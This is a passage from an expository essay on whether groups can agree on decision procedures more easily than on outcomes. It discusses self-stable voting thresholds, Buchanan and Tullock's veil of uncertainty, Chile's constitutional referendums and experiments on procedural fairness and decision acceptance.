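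Hardly anyone would vote that way, and Koray and Slinko conclude that the test was too strong to be useful because it requires a rule to win even against rules that no society would consider. They therefore let the society exclude some rules in advance. If it admits only efficient rules, which never elect an option when everyone prefers some other one, two kinds of rule pass the test. One is dictatorship, and the other is an odd rule that picks, from the efficient options, the one that a designated voter likes least. Their repair also presupposes some procedural agreement, because the society must already agree on which rules to exclude.

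### Whether rules inherit the instability of tastes

The political scientist William Riker thought that rules would be as unstable as the preferences behind them. Political theorists had spent a generation looking for an equilibrium of tastes, an outcome that no majority would want to replace. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, reports that they found one exists rarely, if at all. The simplest case without an equilibrium is the three voters whose majority preferences form a cycle, since two of them always want to replace whatever the group has chosen. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report the same finding and call such results "nihilistic".

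One reply is that institutions supply the stability that tastes lack. For example, a committee that controls which proposals come to a vote can keep a majority from overturning a decision. Riker answered that institutions are only "congealed tastes". According to a passage reproduced in the blog post *egypt and social choice* (2011), rules are themselves products of social decisions, so people who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change it and will often succeed. Instability in rules differs from instability in tastes only in that it probably takes longer to show. If the three voters would get A under one rule, B under a second and C under a third, their majority preferences among the rules form the same cycle as their majority preferences among A, B and C.

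This argument depends on the same assumption as the 100-voter example, that people care only about the results a rule gives them. It is also hard to refute, because even a rule that has lasted a century can be described as one that nobody has overturned yet. Its prediction is nearly the opposite of the stalemate, in which every rule confirms itself. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how a group is allowed to change its rules.

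The Constitution lets the United States Senate write its own rules, including the rules for revising them (Shepsle 2016). Ending debate takes three-fifths of the senators on an ordinary matter but two-thirds on a change to the rules, even though the change itself needs only a majority to pass.

### Thresholds that survive their own use

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) asked which voting rules would last in a group free to change them. In their model, members vote on whether to change the status quo, and a change passes if at least *s* of them support it. The threshold *s* is *self-stable* if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* members prefer it to *s*.

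Once members know whether they want a particular change, a vote on the threshold is pointless, at least for thresholds of a majority or more. If six of ten members want a change that needs seven votes, they would like to lower the threshold to six, but that also takes seven votes. Barbera and Jackson therefore assume that members vote on the threshold earlier, when each knows only how likely she is to favour future changes.

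In their first example, four of ten members are cautious and favour any given change with probability 0.01. The other six are reformers and favour it with probability 0.99. The reformers' ideal threshold is four votes. If a change has three supporters, a reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them, but if it has four, she is probably among them. By the same reasoning, the cautious members' ideal threshold is eight.

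| Threshold | Who would vote to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All ten prefer 4 | Unstable |
| 4 | The four cautious members, who want it higher | Unstable |
| 5 or 6 | The six reformers, who want 4 | Unstable |
| 7 | Six want it lower and four want it higher, but either change takes seven | Stable |
| 8 | The six reformers want it lower, but that takes eight | Stable |
| 9 or 10 | All ten prefer 8 | Unstable |

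Neither stable threshold is stable because the members agree on it. A change passes about 94 percent of the time at a threshold of six, which is simple majority rule here, and about 4 percent of the time at seven. Six of the ten members would therefore keep wanting a lower threshold, but the rule would last anyway. For much the same reason, the survival of an old constitution is weak evidence that people think it fair.

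Other groups have no stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson describe a group of five in which three members are as likely as not to favour a change and the other two are more cautious. If the threshold is two votes, the cautious pair has enough votes to raise it to three. Once it is three, the other members have enough votes to lower it back to two. This is the kind of instability Riker expected. But if all members are equally likely to favour change, they all want majority rule, however high or low that likelihood is.

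The model may explain why many constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws are to pass. Majority rule is always stable if changing it requires unanimity, but a two-thirds requirement isn't always enough. In a group of 16 with five cautious members and eleven reformers, for example, the reformers have the two-thirds they need to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority.

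California had the opposite arrangement. School bonds needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and did so in 2000 by passing Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55 percent. The proposition received 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under the new rule.

### Deciding without agreeing on a procedure

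If voting on which rule to use raises the same problem again, a group could try to reach a decision without choosing a rule. In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich proposes asking each person which procedure they think is right, applying each of those procedures to the group's votes, and adopting the option that results from the most people's chosen procedures.

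Dietrich imagines 30 people electing one of four candidates. Fourteen think plurality is the right procedure, eight favour the Borda count and eight favour the Hare system, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers the votes. Candidate 1 wins under plurality, and candidate 2 wins under the other two. If the group chose its procedure by plurality vote, it would choose plurality and so elect candidate 1. His method elects candidate 2, because 16 of the 30 favour a procedure that elects that candidate.

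Dietrich thinks a group that can't agree on a procedure is unlikely to agree on how to choose one, because there are usually more procedures than options, and procedures are more complicated. The usual hope is the reverse, that agreement grows as the question becomes more procedural.

Dietrich's method works only if people honestly name the procedure they think is right, and he concedes that it is "highly manipulable". If the 100 voters each named the rule that elects their favourite, 40 would name plurality, 35 the runoff and 25 the Condorcet rule, and A would win, as in a plurality vote. He suggests collecting people's views on procedure once, before any particular decision comes up, when they have less reason to answer strategically.

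The method also helps only when different procedures lead to the same result. If a legislature would keep a law and a court would strike it down, the method amounts to a vote on which of them should decide. It considers only the result of each procedure, so it ignores objections to the procedure itself. As a referee pointed out, democrats might object to a benevolent dictator even if he always did what the majority wanted. Finally, Dietrich assumes that a group's own views on procedure should determine how it decides. Someone who thinks that a constitutional court should protect minorities whatever the public thinks of courts has no reason to accept this assumption.

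### A vote among voting theorists

If disagreement about voting rules came mostly from ignorance or self-interest, specialists choosing a rule for an imaginary election should agree more than other people. Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports a small test. In the summer of 2010, 22 researchers at a workshop on voting procedures in Normandy voted on the best rule for their town to use to elect its mayor. They chose among 18 rules that participants had nominated, using approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as she likes and the option with the most approvals wins.

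| Rule | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Alternative vote (another name for the Hare system) | 10 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 9 |
| Kemeny (the ranking closest to the voters' rankings) | 8 |
| Two-round runoff | 6 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Range voting | 2 |
| Plurality | 0 |

The other ten rules received between zero and six approvals. Approval voting was the only rule that more than half of the experts approved, and seven experts did not approve it. The chance that two experts agreed on whether to approve it is 0.57, and the minimum possible is 0.50. Agreement on a single best rule was much lower. If each expert's vote is divided equally among the rules she approved, approval voting gets less than a quarter of the total, and the chance that two experts pick the same rule is about 0.12.

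The voters agreed less about plurality being the worst rule than their unanimous ballots suggest. Nicholas Miller approved two other rules, but he wrote that plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections because they usually come down to two candidates. Dan Felsenthal later ranked all 18 rules for Laslier and put plurality 14th, two places above approval voting.

Felsenthal also put range voting last, and Laslier put it first. They know the same theorems, but they disagree about whether a 51 percent majority with a slight preference should outweigh 49 percent with a strong one. Felsenthal thinks it should, and denies that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Laslier thinks it shouldn't. This is close to a dispute about substantive values, as Walzer would expect.

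The exercise was improvised, and Laslier lists its defects. Some participants were thinking of a whole town voting and others of a city council. Nobody had much time to think or coordinate, which at least made strategic voting difficult. Half the participants later wrote short statements, and several didn't remember exactly how they had voted.

Approval voting won a vote held under approval voting, and the 100-voter example suggests that the choice of rule may have affected the result. William Gehrlein made this point in his statement. Nicolaus Tideman wrote that he would not have chosen the best rule this way. He wanted the experts to rank the rules so that they could be compared in pairs, as his own favourite rule does with candidates. Moshé Machover thought that majority rule should govern the choice of a rule, so he approved only rules that elect the Condorcet winner.

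William Zwicker had suggested the approval ballot as a "conversational grenade" when the discussion was stuck. He expected the group to split over it and was surprised when nobody objected. Approval ballots don't record rankings, so nobody can check whether head-to-head votes would have produced a different winner.

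## Choosing rules before knowing whom they will favour

The 100 voters reached a stalemate over voting rules because each of them could see which option every rule would elect. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock instead imagined people choosing a rule for a long series of decisions, most of which nobody can foresee. They can't tell whether they will usually win or lose, so self-interest gives them a reason to want a rule that works well for an average member of the group. Buchanan later called this condition the veil of uncertainty. It would explain how people could agree on procedure without being fair-minded.

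### Two costs and the best size of majority

The theory begins with one person deciding how many members of a group must agree before it acts. She faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are what other people's decisions impose on her. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort she spends reaching agreement.

External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, gives the extreme case of a town where any one resident can order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets a better street and pays only a small part of the bill, so the town repairs far too many streets. Fewer wasteful orders get through if two residents have to agree, and if everyone has to agree, nobody pays for repairs she doesn't want.

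Decision-making costs rise with the number of people who must agree, and steeply near unanimity. When a project needs six supporters out of ten, the others can ignore a member who demands too much for his vote and turn to someone else. When it needs all ten, each member can hold out for most of the gain, and many worthwhile projects never happen. Buchanan and Tullock count the loss of those projects as a decision-making cost. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision-making costs were the only ones.

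The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs, and it need not be a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason in either cost for 51 percent to be much better than 49 percent. They also expected people to want different rules for different subjects. A homeowner may want near-unanimity among neighbours before the town changes what one of them can build, but accept a much smaller majority for mosquito control.

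To illustrate how the costs trade off, suppose each member of a group of five favours any given proposal with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and that the only decision-making cost is losing a change one wanted. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the group overrules a member when she opposes a proposal and at least three of the other four favour it, which has a chance of 1/2 × 5/16, or 5/32. The group blocks a change she wanted when she favours it and at most one of the others does, which has the same chance.

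| Votes needed | Chance of being overruled | Chance of being blocked | Expected loss if both hurt equally | Expected loss if being overruled hurts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 | 20/32 |
| 4 of 5 | 1/32 | 11/32 | 12/32 | 14/32 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 15/32 | 15/32 | 15/32 |

If an unwanted change hurts as much as the blocking of a wanted one, simple majority is best. If it hurts three times as much, 4-of-5 is best. In general, if it hurts *r* times as much, the expected loss is (5*r* + 5)/32 under simple majority, (*r* + 11)/32 under 4-of-5 and 15/32 under unanimity. Simple majority is therefore the best of these three rules when *r* is below 1.5, 4-of-5 when *r* is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity when *r* is above 4.

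All five members face the same odds, so they have no conflict of interest over the rule, but they can still disagree about *r*. If three members think *r* is 1 and two think it is 3, the three want simple majority and the two want 4-of-5. A member who puts *r* at 3 may expect most changes to turn out badly. She may also believe that a group wrongs someone more by acting against them than by failing to help them, which is a substantive value. Barbera and Jackson found that members who are equally likely to favour change all want majority rule, but this holds only if everyone weighs the two losses equally.

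### What makes people uncertain

Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue in *The Reason of Rules* that people are uncertain how a rule will affect them because rules are general and permanent. A dairy farmer will almost surely oppose a cut in the government's support for milk prices, but he might back a rule against government interference with any price, because he can't easily work out whether he would gain or lose overall. People also find it harder to predict a rule's effects on them over many years than over one. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that the scope for agreement is "necessarily wider" for rules than for outcomes under those rules.

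They expected uncertain people to be cautious as well as impartial. Almost nobody would accept a rule that picks one citizen at random and lets him decide who goes to prison, though everyone has the same chance of being picked. The same caution may also explain why people reject making laws by drawing one voter's ballot. Estlund had used that rejection to show that fairness can't be the only reason for majority rule.

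The word "necessarily" is too strong, because a lasting rule leaves people unsure whom it will favour only if their positions change. Under the United States Constitution every state has two senators, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote without its consent. Few rules are more permanent, but in 1787 everyone knew that this one would favour small states, and Delaware had instructed its delegates not to give up the equal vote. When people already know whom a rule will favour, making it permanent gives them more reason to fight over it.

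Buchanan and Tullock assumed that everyone has to agree at the constitutional stage. This let them set aside the regress of needing rules for choosing rules, and it prevents anyone from imposing a rule that serves only their own side. But anyone who expects to do better under the existing arrangements can then block a fair rule as easily as a partisan one.

They also conceded that the theory has "little relevance" to a society split into racial, religious or ethnic blocs, where one bloc already has a clear advantage. Muslim women in Quebec who wear headscarves are in roughly this position, since they can predict which side of a majority vote on headscarves they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock didn't want to overemphasize the exception, and thought that some movement between groups would keep coalitions temporary. But people change their incomes or jobs more often than their religion, so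 the theory probably works better for rules about taxes than for rules about religious symbols.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and a thicker veil

A thought experiment can remove fixed blocs. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or place in society. Liberty Fund (2013) calls Buchanan's account "less stylized" because it has no formal veil and relies on people's uncertainty about future circumstances. Brennan and Buchanan thought this an advantage. They cite the objection that real people may be unable to choose as if they didn't know who they are, whereas their own theory requires only that people be unsure how a rule will affect them.

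The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar veil in the 1950s. His chooser assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and picks the arrangement that gives her the highest expected well-being. In a society of *n* people with well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected well-being is the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, so she chooses as an average utilitarian would. Rawls's choosers don't assign those probabilities. They choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other, a rule called *maximin*. This leads them to equal basic liberties and the difference principle.

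| | Well-being of three people | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 10, 50, 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Society B | 25, 30, 35 | 30 | 25 |

Harsanyi's chooser prefers society A and Rawls's prefers society B. The figures are invented and already include any dislike of risk, so the choice depends only on how the chooser reasons behind the veil.

Harsanyi thought maximin was an absurd way to make decisions. In a 1975 article he imagined a New Yorker offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin she would have to stay, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls had already said that maximin is not meant for ordinary risks. He thought it suited a choice in which people can't estimate the odds, don't care much about gains above a decent minimum, and might otherwise end up in a position they couldn't accept. He and Harsanyi disagreed partly about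 whether people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities or should assign equal ones.

Neither could have been defending a personal interest, since nobody behind the veil knows her own interests. They agreed that an impartial choice should settle what is just, but reached different principles. Removing self-interest therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, even between two people who accept nearly the same procedure.

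### Interests and theories

*Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice* (Vanberg and Buchanan, 1989) divides what economists usually call preferences into interests, meaning what a person wants to happen to her, and theories, meaning what she thinks a rule will do. Her choice of a rule depends on both. Contracts deal mainly with conflicting interests, and discussion with conflicting theories. The veil of uncertainty reduces only conflicts of interest. It may even leave more room for disagreement about theories, because the effects of a rule that covers every price for fifty years are harder to predict than those of one price cut.

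Buchanan thought that disagreement about theories was the easier kind to resolve. In a passage reproduced in Vanberg's *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* (2026), Buchanan says that analysis and argument can help at the constitutional stage because each person is "removed from the moment of pure conflict". That is plausible for questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether a two-thirds rule would stop most tax rises. But evidence can't show how much worse it is to overrule someone than to refuse a change she wants, so people's answers to that question depend on their values.

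Berggren (2026), in *Truth-Commitment and Constitutional Choice*, adds such values to Buchanan and Tullock's model as a measure of how strongly citizens moralise politics. Stronger moralising can raise the majority that is best for the group, and may also raise the lowest total cost. The same happens in the five-person example if moralising makes an unwanted change hurt more. As *r* rises from 1 to 4, the best rule moves from simple majority to 4-of-5 and then towards unanimity, while the lowest expected loss grows from 10/32 to 15/32. Two citizens who moralise politics to different degrees could therefore want different majority rules, even if neither knows whom the rules will favour.

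Uncertainty also gives people less reason to work on rules at all. A good rule benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to design it, while a special privilege rewards the group that lobbied for it. Buchanan's theory was meant to reconcile self-interested people, but he eventually argued that citizens need a sense of duty to take part in constitutional debate, which he called an "ethic of constitutional citizenship".

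### Doubts about real choosers

The economist Bryan Caplan says in Bet On It's *Magna Carta Club* that a veil may apply to a few constitutional rules, but that most of them permanently lock in existing political advantages. He cites the United States Constitution as evidence, and proposed reading Magna Carta as another test of his view against Buchanan's. Writers sympathetic to Buchanan's approach have milder doubts. Van den Hauwe (1997), in *Public Choice, Constitutional Political Economy, and Law and Economics*, says that it may be unrealistic to assume that everyone is equally likely to end up in the majority. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, accepts that uncertainty substantially widens the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether it does so enough for unanimity.

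Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, accepts that people pursue their own advantage when they choose rules, as they do in everyday politics. He concludes that the choice of rules needs higher rules that discourage people from seeking privileges. This brings back the regress of rules for choosing rules that Buchanan and Tullock had put aside.

People may also doubt that a general rule will stay general. Young (2023) argues in *The limits of generality for constitutional design* that simply writing equal treatment into a constitution is unlikely to produce it. A dairy farmer who expects politicians to make exceptions for wheat has little reason to accept a general rule that ends his own government support.

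Some people do think far enough ahead that they can't tell which rules will favour them. Vermeule (2001) describes an intermediate kind of veil, in which a decision will mostly affect the decision-maker's descendants, whose circumstances she can't predict. George Mason of Virginia made this argument at the Philadelphia convention of 1787, telling the other delegates that within a few years the descendants of the rich would be spread through the lowest classes. Mason enslaved many people, and no one at the convention represented them or their descendants.

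### The votes at Philadelphia

Historians and economists have long argued about how far the delegates followed their interests. In 1913 the historian Charles Beard claimed that the Constitution served the property interests of the men who wrote it, especially those who held government debt. In the 1980s the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt tested a version of this claim statistically. The convention recorded votes only by state, so McGuire and Ohsfeldt inferred how individual delegates voted on 16 questions from notes and speeches. They found that the economic interests of delegates and their constituents helped explain the votes on particular clauses. Jac Heckelman and Keith Dougherty later argued that some of the inferred votes were wrong, and their corrections changed some of the results.

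The political scientists Calvin Jillson and Cecil Eubanks found a pattern closer to Buchanan's theory. In a 1984 article, they argued that delegates divided by political principle over general questions, such as the scope and form of the national government, and by state and regional interest over details, such as the allocation of votes. If they are right, delegates were less sure whom their choices on the general questions would favour, but those with different principles still disagreed.

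One of the details was the size of the majority needed to pass laws regulating trade. Many Southern delegates wanted to require two-thirds, because their states exported crops and they feared that a Northern majority in Congress would pass shipping laws to benefit Northern merchants. Northern delegates wanted a simple majority. The convention chose the simple majority as part of a bargain that also stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Buchanan and Tullock's chooser sets the majority by estimating the burden it will place on her over many unknown decisions, but these delegates knew which laws were coming and which region would pass them.

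The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster, who compared constitution-making from eighteenth-century Philadelphia and Paris to eastern Europe after 1989, gave a reason to expect this. Countries usually write constitutions during a crisis, when passions are strong and people are thinking about the near future. Elster also thought that speakers in a public debate have to present their interests as principles, and may then have to honour those principles, while a closed meeting makes it easier to bargain and to change one's mind. Assemblies can also limit their members' personal stake in the outcome in advance, as the French one did in 1791 when it barred its members from the next legislature.

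### Chile's two attempts

Chile adopted its constitution in 1980, under the military dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. In November 2019, after weeks of mass protest, parties from left and right agreed on a way to replace it. Voters would decide whether they wanted a new constitution and who should write it. The body they chose would have to approve each part by a two-thirds majority, and voters would then accept or reject the whole text in a final referendum.

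| Vote | Result | Turnout | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020: have a new constitution? | 78% yes | 51% | Voluntary |
| October 2020: who should write it? | 79% for a fully elected convention | 51% | Voluntary |
| May 2021: election of the convention | Main right-wing list wins 37 of 155 seats | 43% | Voluntary |
| September 2022: adopt the convention's text? | 62% no | 86% | Compulsory |
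| May 2023: election of a second body | Right-wing parties win 34 of 51 seats | 85% | Compulsory |
| December 2023: adopt the second text? | 56% no | 84% | Compulsory |

The two-thirds rule is the best example here of people agreeing on a procedure before they knew whom it would favour. Right-wing parties had usually won more than a third of the seats in Chilean elections, so they could expect the rule to give them a veto. In the 2021 election they won less than a quarter, and their opponents wrote the draft constitution without needing their votes. Critics called the draft too long, too left-wing and too radical. For the second attempt the threshold was three-fifths, and the left won too few seats for a veto.

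On the measure of agreement used for the Canadian surveys, two Chilean voters picked at random had a 0.67 chance of giving the same answer about who should write the constitution, and a 0.53 chance of giving the same answer about the 2022 text. The gap is weak evidence that people agree more on procedure than on substance, because the procedural question offered two kinds of assembly, while the other asked people to accept or reject 388 articles at once. Those who voted for an elected convention may also have expected it to write the constitution they wanted.

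The change from voluntary to compulsory voting makes the two results even harder to compare. About 5.9 million people voted for a new constitution in 2020, and just under 4.9 million voted for the text in 2022, so at least a million or so of the original supporters did not vote for it. But more than 9 million registered voters had not voted yes in 2020, and in principle they could have cast all 7.9 million votes against the text. Although that is very unlikely, the totals can't show how many people supported the procedure and then disliked what it produced.

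Both sides accepted the referendum results, and the 1980 constitution stayed in force. But after the first defeat, the parties in Congress changed the procedure, replacing the large convention with a much smaller elected council and appointing a commission of experts to write the first draft.

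## Experiments on whether a fair process makes people accept decisions they dislike

Chileans on both sides accepted two referendum results, but they might have accepted the same results from a court just as quietly. To measure how much a procedure adds to acceptance, researchers have to give similar people the same unwelcome decision, made by different procedures, and compare their reactions. Psychologists began doing this in the 1970s, and their results became known as the fair process effect. Political scientists in Sweden later ran similar experiments on public decisions, including a ban on religious symbols in schools, and found that the procedure made little difference.

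### What people look for in a process

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker distinguished *process control*, the chance to present evidence and arguments in a dispute, from *decision control*, a say in the final decision. They thought that litigants would let a judge decide if they could keep process control. In one experiment from their group, students playing a business game stood trial for spying on a rival firm. Some had a lawyer arguing on their side, while others faced a single investigator who worked for the judge. Those with their own lawyer found the trial fairer and more satisfying, whether they won or lost.

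Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, interviewed 652 Chicago residents who in the past year had called the police, been stopped by them or gone to court. They said how fair the process was and answered questions about features that Thibaut, Walker and the psychologist Gerald Leventhal had proposed as marks of fairness. The weights below come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature contributes if the others stay the same.

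| What people judged | Weight in perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| How hard the authorities tried to be fair | 0.30 |
| Honesty | 0.23 |
| Politeness and concern for rights | 0.21 |
| Chance to state their case and influence the decision | 0.17 |
| Quality of the decision-making | 0.17 |
| Knowing of somewhere to complain | 0.14 |
| Absence of bias | 0.07 |
| Consistency with past treatment, expectations and other people's treatment | 0.04 (not significant) |

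The officials' conduct and apparent motives have the largest weights. A rule that guarantees a hearing or an appeal can't make a police officer try hard to be fair. Tyler and Allan Lind later condensed the list to voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives.

Tyler also compared fairness with favourable results and treatment as explanations of people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities. Fairness explained on average 24 percent of the variation that favourability left unexplained, while favourability added only about 1 percent to what fairness explained. He warned that the data were correlational, so he couldn't firmly establish cause and effect. For example, a driver who gets off with a warning may call the officer fair because of the warning. The analysis would then count an effect of the outcome as an effect of fairness.

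### Why process might matter most to losers

Psychologists have explained the fair process effect in several ways. Thibaut and Walker attributed it to self-interest, since someone who loses under a fair procedure can expect better results from it later. Lind and Tyler argued in a 1988 book that people also read an authority's treatment of them as a sign of their standing in the group. Lind and two colleagues supported this view in 1990 with an experiment in which some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students still rated the process as fairer than students who had no chance to comment did, although students who commented before the decision rated it highest.

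Robert Folger proposed that losers resent a bad result most when they can easily imagine a better one, and that an unfair procedure makes this easy. On a related account, people look for the cause of an unpleasant surprise, and an unfair official is an obvious candidate.

These explanations have different implications for disputes over values. If people accept fair procedures out of self-interest, a Muslim teacher in Quebec has little reason to accept a majority vote on headscarves, since she can expect to lose the next one too. If she cares about her standing in the province, a respectful hearing might still make her more willing to accept the result. But a law that bars her from wearing her headscarf at work also sends a message about her standing, and the hearing may not outweigh it.

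In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples of workers, litigants, students and others. A fair process usually improved reactions most when the outcome was bad. In one experiment, Jerald Greenberg paid some students less than they had earned for a clerical task, and varied how well he justified the payment and how considerately he treated them. Students stole the most money when they were underpaid, given a poor justification and treated inconsiderately.

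A fair process can matter more to losers than to winners and still matter much less than the result. Suppose average acceptance on a ten-point scale is 2 for people who lose by an unfair process, 4 for those who lose by a fair one, 8 for those who win by an unfair one and 8.5 for those who win by a fair one. Fairness then raises acceptance by 2 points among losers and half a point among winners, which is consistent with the review. But winning raises acceptance by 6 points under the unfair process and 4.5 points under the fair one.

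The review is also weaker evidence than the number of samples suggests. Its main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction between process and outcome on at least one major measure, and a footnote describes several that found none. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not do a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things, from theft to job performance. Most measured commitment, trust or satisfaction. A few, including one of litigants in court-run arbitration, measured acceptance and found the same pattern.

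Self-esteem was an exception. Among 69 students who had just received exam results, the outcome affected self-esteem more when they thought the marking was fair, presumably because a student who fails a fair exam has nobody else to blame.

### Tyler's studies of Congress

Most of this research concerned decisions about individuals, such as a pay rise or a verdict. In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), Tyler tested whether the effect extended to national policy. Interviewers telephoned 502 adults around San Francisco and described a committee of Congress deciding whether to keep giving federal aid to hospitals that perform abortions. The description varied in whether the members represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether the committee let everyone speak or met behind closed doors, and whether it recommended keeping or ending the aid. Interviewers had already asked people for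 their own views, so Tyler knew whether the recommendation matched what each person wanted.

A second sample of 502 heard a similar story about job training for Black Americans. Both samples said how likely they would be to vote for a congressional candidate who supported the committee's decision. The figures below are *F* values, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within each group.

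| What varied | Abortion | Job training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the respondent agreed with the decision | 79.8 | 50.2 |
| Open hearings | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| Balanced committee | 6.6 | 8.8 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, and Tyler took them as strong evidence that fair procedures make authority legitimate. He also said that agreement with the outcome was the main direct influence, which summaries of this research often leave out.

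But *F* values exaggerate the gap, because they grow with the square of the difference between groups. Their square roots are roughly proportional to the differences themselves. By that measure, agreeing with the decision had about three times the effect of open hearings when the issue was abortion, and about twice the effect when it was job training. Open hearings and a balanced committee together had a little under two-thirds of the effect of agreeing with the decision when the issue was abortion, and nearly the same effect when it was job training. A government that improves several parts of its process at once may therefore gain more than the effect of any one of them suggests.

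Another reason the question about voting makes the outcome look more important is that it asks people to support a politician who backed the decision, which is much more than accepting it. Someone could accept a law on abortion and still vote against everyone who wanted it.

In both experiments, people who agreed with the decision also thought the committee was fairer. This had little effect on Tyler's conclusions because he controlled the procedure himself, but it would be a serious problem in a survey that only asks people how fair a process was.

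### The Swedish experiments

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) tried to measure each step from the actual procedure to acceptance of the decision. In 2009 they had surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 varied the procedure experimentally, and three of those measured acceptance of a decision. They then ran 27 experiments, using twelve data collections in Sweden.

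Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes. In most of these, participants said whether they supported a ban on religious symbols in their local schools. They read that experts, local politicians or voters in a referendum could decide the matter, then learned who had decided and what the decision was. They rated how fairly the matter had been handled and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision", each on a seven-point scale.

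The other nine took place in school classes and involved real money. The researchers gave each class the equivalent of about $290 on average, and the students discussed whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. A randomly chosen procedure then settled the question.

The first experiment compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by experts. The 312 participants were adults waiting for buses and trains at Gothenburg's main station. The estimates below are based on variables scaled from 0 to 1.

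| Link | Effect |
|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts, on perceived fairness | 0.285 |
| Perceived fairness, on acceptance | 0.378 |
| Favourable outcome, on perceived fairness | 0.196 |
| Favourable outcome, directly on acceptance | 0.323 |
| Referendum instead of experts, directly on acceptance | −0.011 |

To find the total effect of a change, multiply the effects along each indirect path and add the direct effect:

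Referendum: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097

Favourable outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

On the original seven-point scale, the referendum raises acceptance by about 0.6 points and a favourable outcome raises it by about 2.4.

A study that only asked people how fair the process seemed would report an effect of 0.378, almost four times the effect of the referendum. That figure compares someone who thinks the process completely unfair with someone who thinks it completely fair, and no government can move a person that far by changing who decides. The switch to a referendum covered 0.285 of the distance, and winning covered 0.196 with no change in procedure. A survey that compares people who call a process fair with people who don't is therefore partly comparing winners with losers, and using it to predict the effect of a better procedure will give too high an estimate.

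Esaiasson and colleagues write that the outcome was "consistently about twice as strong" as the procedure, but the gap in their own figures is larger. The ratio is about four to one in the first experiment, and it is as low as about two to one in only three of the 27. The average of the published totals, not weighted by sample size, is 0.04 for the procedure and 0.33 for the outcome. The outcome had a significant effect in all 27 experiments, and the procedure in seven. Some samples had fewer than a hundred people, so a few of the experiments that found no significant effect of procedure may have been too small to detect a modest one.

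The choice of comparisons also made an effect of procedure easier to find. Fifteen of them compared a referendum or class vote with a decision by experts or representatives, and the researchers think a direct vote is probably the most effective tool a democratic government has for getting people to accept decisions. It rarely mattered whether experts or representatives decided. Letting students discuss the money before an expert decided made the process seem fairer to them, but barely changed their acceptance of the decision.

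Among the school classes, procedure had the clearest effect when the experimenters broke it. After a class had voted, they sometimes forced a second vote to help the losing side. Letting the first vote stand raised acceptance by 0.135, compared with 0.249 for a favourable outcome. Governments may lose more acceptance by breaking a rule than they would gain by choosing a better one.

Real losses also seem to have mattered less than imagined ones. In the nine classroom experiments, the average effect of the outcome was about 0.21. When two small groups of students only imagined the same choice between charity and a party, the effect was above 0.5. People may overestimate how much they would resent losing, or classmates who will spend years together may have more reason to accept a decision. Since 18 of the 27 experiments used vignettes, the overall average may exaggerate the importance of outcomes.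 But the effect of the procedure was also smaller when the money was real.

The researchers then repeated the test on a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, using a prominent national issue at the time, whether towns should be able to ban begging. People thought a referendum was fairer than a decision by the local council. But holding a referendum raised their acceptance of the decision by only 0.024, which isn't significantly different from zero, while a favourable outcome raised it by 0.416.

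The Swedish team also looked for the pattern that Brockner and Wiesenfeld described, in which process matters most to people who lose, and found no evidence of it. The two sets of studies differ in so many ways that it isn't clear why their results differ. Perhaps a worker who loses her job learns something about her employer from how he tells her, while a voter learns little about her own standing from hearing that a council decided rather than a referendum.

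### What defenders of fair process can reply

Much of the original research studied police officers, judges and employers dealing with one person at a time. Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind suggested that process may matter less when people react collectively to a policy. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that this may be true and limit their claim to policy decisions. This narrows the dispute between the two camps, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to settle a public disagreement over values with a fair procedure, because settling one is a policy decision.

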